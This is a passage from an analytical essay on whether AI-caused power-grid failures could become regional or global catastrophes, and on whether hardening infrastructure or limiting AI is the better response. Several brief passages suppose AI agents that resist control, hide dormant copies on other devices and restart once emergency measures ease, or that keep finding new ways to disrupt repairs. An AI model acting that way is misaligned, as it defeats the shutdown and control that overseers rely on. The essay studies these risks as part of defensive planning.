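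Much of the disagreement is about assumptions. The $1 trillion estimate is for the most extreme version of the Lloyd's scenario, and a milder version comes to $243 billion. The total depends on how many generators the attackers destroy, how long replacements take, and how many years of lost output the model counts.

GovAI also doubts that attackers could easily cause so much damage. A $100 billion blackout would be roughly 10,000 times as disruptive as any cyberattack on a grid so far. Counting the Ukrainian attack as six hours without power for 225,000 customers gives 1.35 million customer-hours. Cutting off 100 million people for a week would come to 16.8 billion person-hours, about 12,000 times as many.

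According to GovAI, the main obstacle for attackers is coordinating many different skills against dozens or hundreds of targets. The Council on Foreign Relations describes a more worrying scenario in which losing just nine transformers could cause widespread outages. The two views are partly compatible, because starting a blackout takes fewer successful attacks than preventing engineers from ending it.

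GovAI's analysis concerns people who misuse AI, so it applies only indirectly to an agent acting on its own. Large groups of agents might also coordinate well, as the message boards in the 2026 incidents suggest. GovAI thinks that AI that could help less skilled attackers do $100 billion of damage would probably pose more serious risks in other areas. It considers a $10 billion attack qualitatively easier than a $100 billion one.

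### How a failure could become a global catastrophe

A global catastrophe would have to spread across grids that have no electrical connection to each other. A frequency disturbance in Texas cannot reach Japan, but faulty software can. In July 2024 a bad update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many machines needed someone to repair them by hand. Most were working again within a week, partly because electricity and phones had not failed.

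Recovery would be much slower if several sectors failed at once. A hospital can run on diesel generators for a few days before it needs more fuel. Fuel depots need electricity for their pumps, drivers need phones to find out where to go, and companies need a way to pay them. The engineers restarting the grid also need fuel and phones. Each service might have a good emergency plan that assumes the others still work.

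Repeated disruption could also keep a grid from restarting. Suppose a complete restart takes 16 hours and any new disturbance forces engineers to begin again. If disturbances happen at random, once every *d* hours on average, the expected time until a restart succeeds is

*d* × (e^(16/*d*) − 1) hours

This is about 23 hours with one disturbance a day, 51 hours with one every eight hours, and about nine days with one every four hours. The assumption is pessimistic because engineers can usually keep some islands running, but the calculation shows why they need to remove the cause before they reconnect everything. Gruetzemacher makes the same point about AI agents that resist control, which might leave dormant copies on other devices and restart once people relax their emergency measures.

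Repairs might also fail. Manufacturers build the largest transformers to order, and a replacement can take years to arrive. A utility may have a few spares, but not enough to replace dozens. If the damage lasted long enough for skilled staff to leave or for water systems to stop working, a region could become harder to repair each week.

The response could itself cause a catastrophe. For the most severe incidents, Gruetzemacher's plan includes shutting down power and industrial production, and accepting catastrophic side effects to prevent extinction. Officials might be right to do this if a system really threatened humanity, but if they acted on a false alarm, they would cause a disaster needlessly.

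### Why it might stay regional and recoverable

A sceptic can point out that people have ended every large blackout so far. Iberia had power again the next morning. Even in Puerto Rico, where the outage lasted most of a year and thousands died, society did not collapse. Interfering with repairs would also not serve an ordinary optimiser's objective. Once the battery company disconnects its solver, engineers still face a difficult restart, but the solver can no longer disrupt it. The repeated disturbances in the calculation above would require either a program that nobody had identified or an agent that kept finding new ways in.

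This case is strong for a single program and a single grid. Its main weakness is that the recoveries it relies on had outside help. Crews in Ukraine reconnected customers to a grid that was still running, Spain and Portugal had neighbouring grids that still had power, and Puerto Rico received workers and equipment from the mainland. If many regions failed at once, each would have to rely much more on its own staff and spare parts.

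The record therefore suggests that a failure on one grid would be regional and recoverable, but it includes no case of many grids failing at once. The review by Stix and colleagues cannot supply that evidence, because its scenarios are invented. It also sorts them by final outcome, so a scenario in which failing infrastructure led to human extinction would appear under extinction.

### Hardening infrastructure instead of halting AI

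Some people, such as the broadcaster Timandra Harkness, conclude that governments should concentrate on making sure infrastructure can withstand unforeseen problems. Writing in UnHerd (2026), Harkness opposes a British bill that would prohibit the development of superintelligent AI, and calls attempts to prevent increasingly autonomous AI "futile". Harkness's examples include the fire at a single substation that closed Heathrow Airport and the Iberian blackout, which Harkness wrongly says lasted "for days on end".

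Hardening has a clear advantage over a ban on superintelligence in the battery example, because the ban would not affect a solver that does simple arithmetic. Spare transformers, tested black-start stations and breakers that people can close by hand would help whether the cause was a solver, an AI agent, a criminal or a storm. Governments could agree to pay for them without agreeing about how dangerous AI is.

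Hardening the grid is less convincing as a replacement for limits on AI. Infrastructure takes years to improve and AI models change much faster, so slower AI development would give utilities more time. Hardening also does little about dangers that do not involve infrastructure, such as engineered pandemics, which account for two of the 12 concrete scenarios in the review. Harkness does not explain why governments could not both harden the grid and limit AI.

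Gruetzemacher makes a fuller case for resilience, which he says governments can start building now and will find politically easier than pausing AI development. His proposals include physical controls that let people shut down energy infrastructure quickly and hardware that requires cryptographic authorisation before autonomous systems can act. He also wants more secure supplies of food and medicine and more backup power equipment, so that an emergency shutdown does less harm. Officials would then be more willing to order a shutdown, because stopping a dangerous agent would not mean leaving hospitals without electricity.
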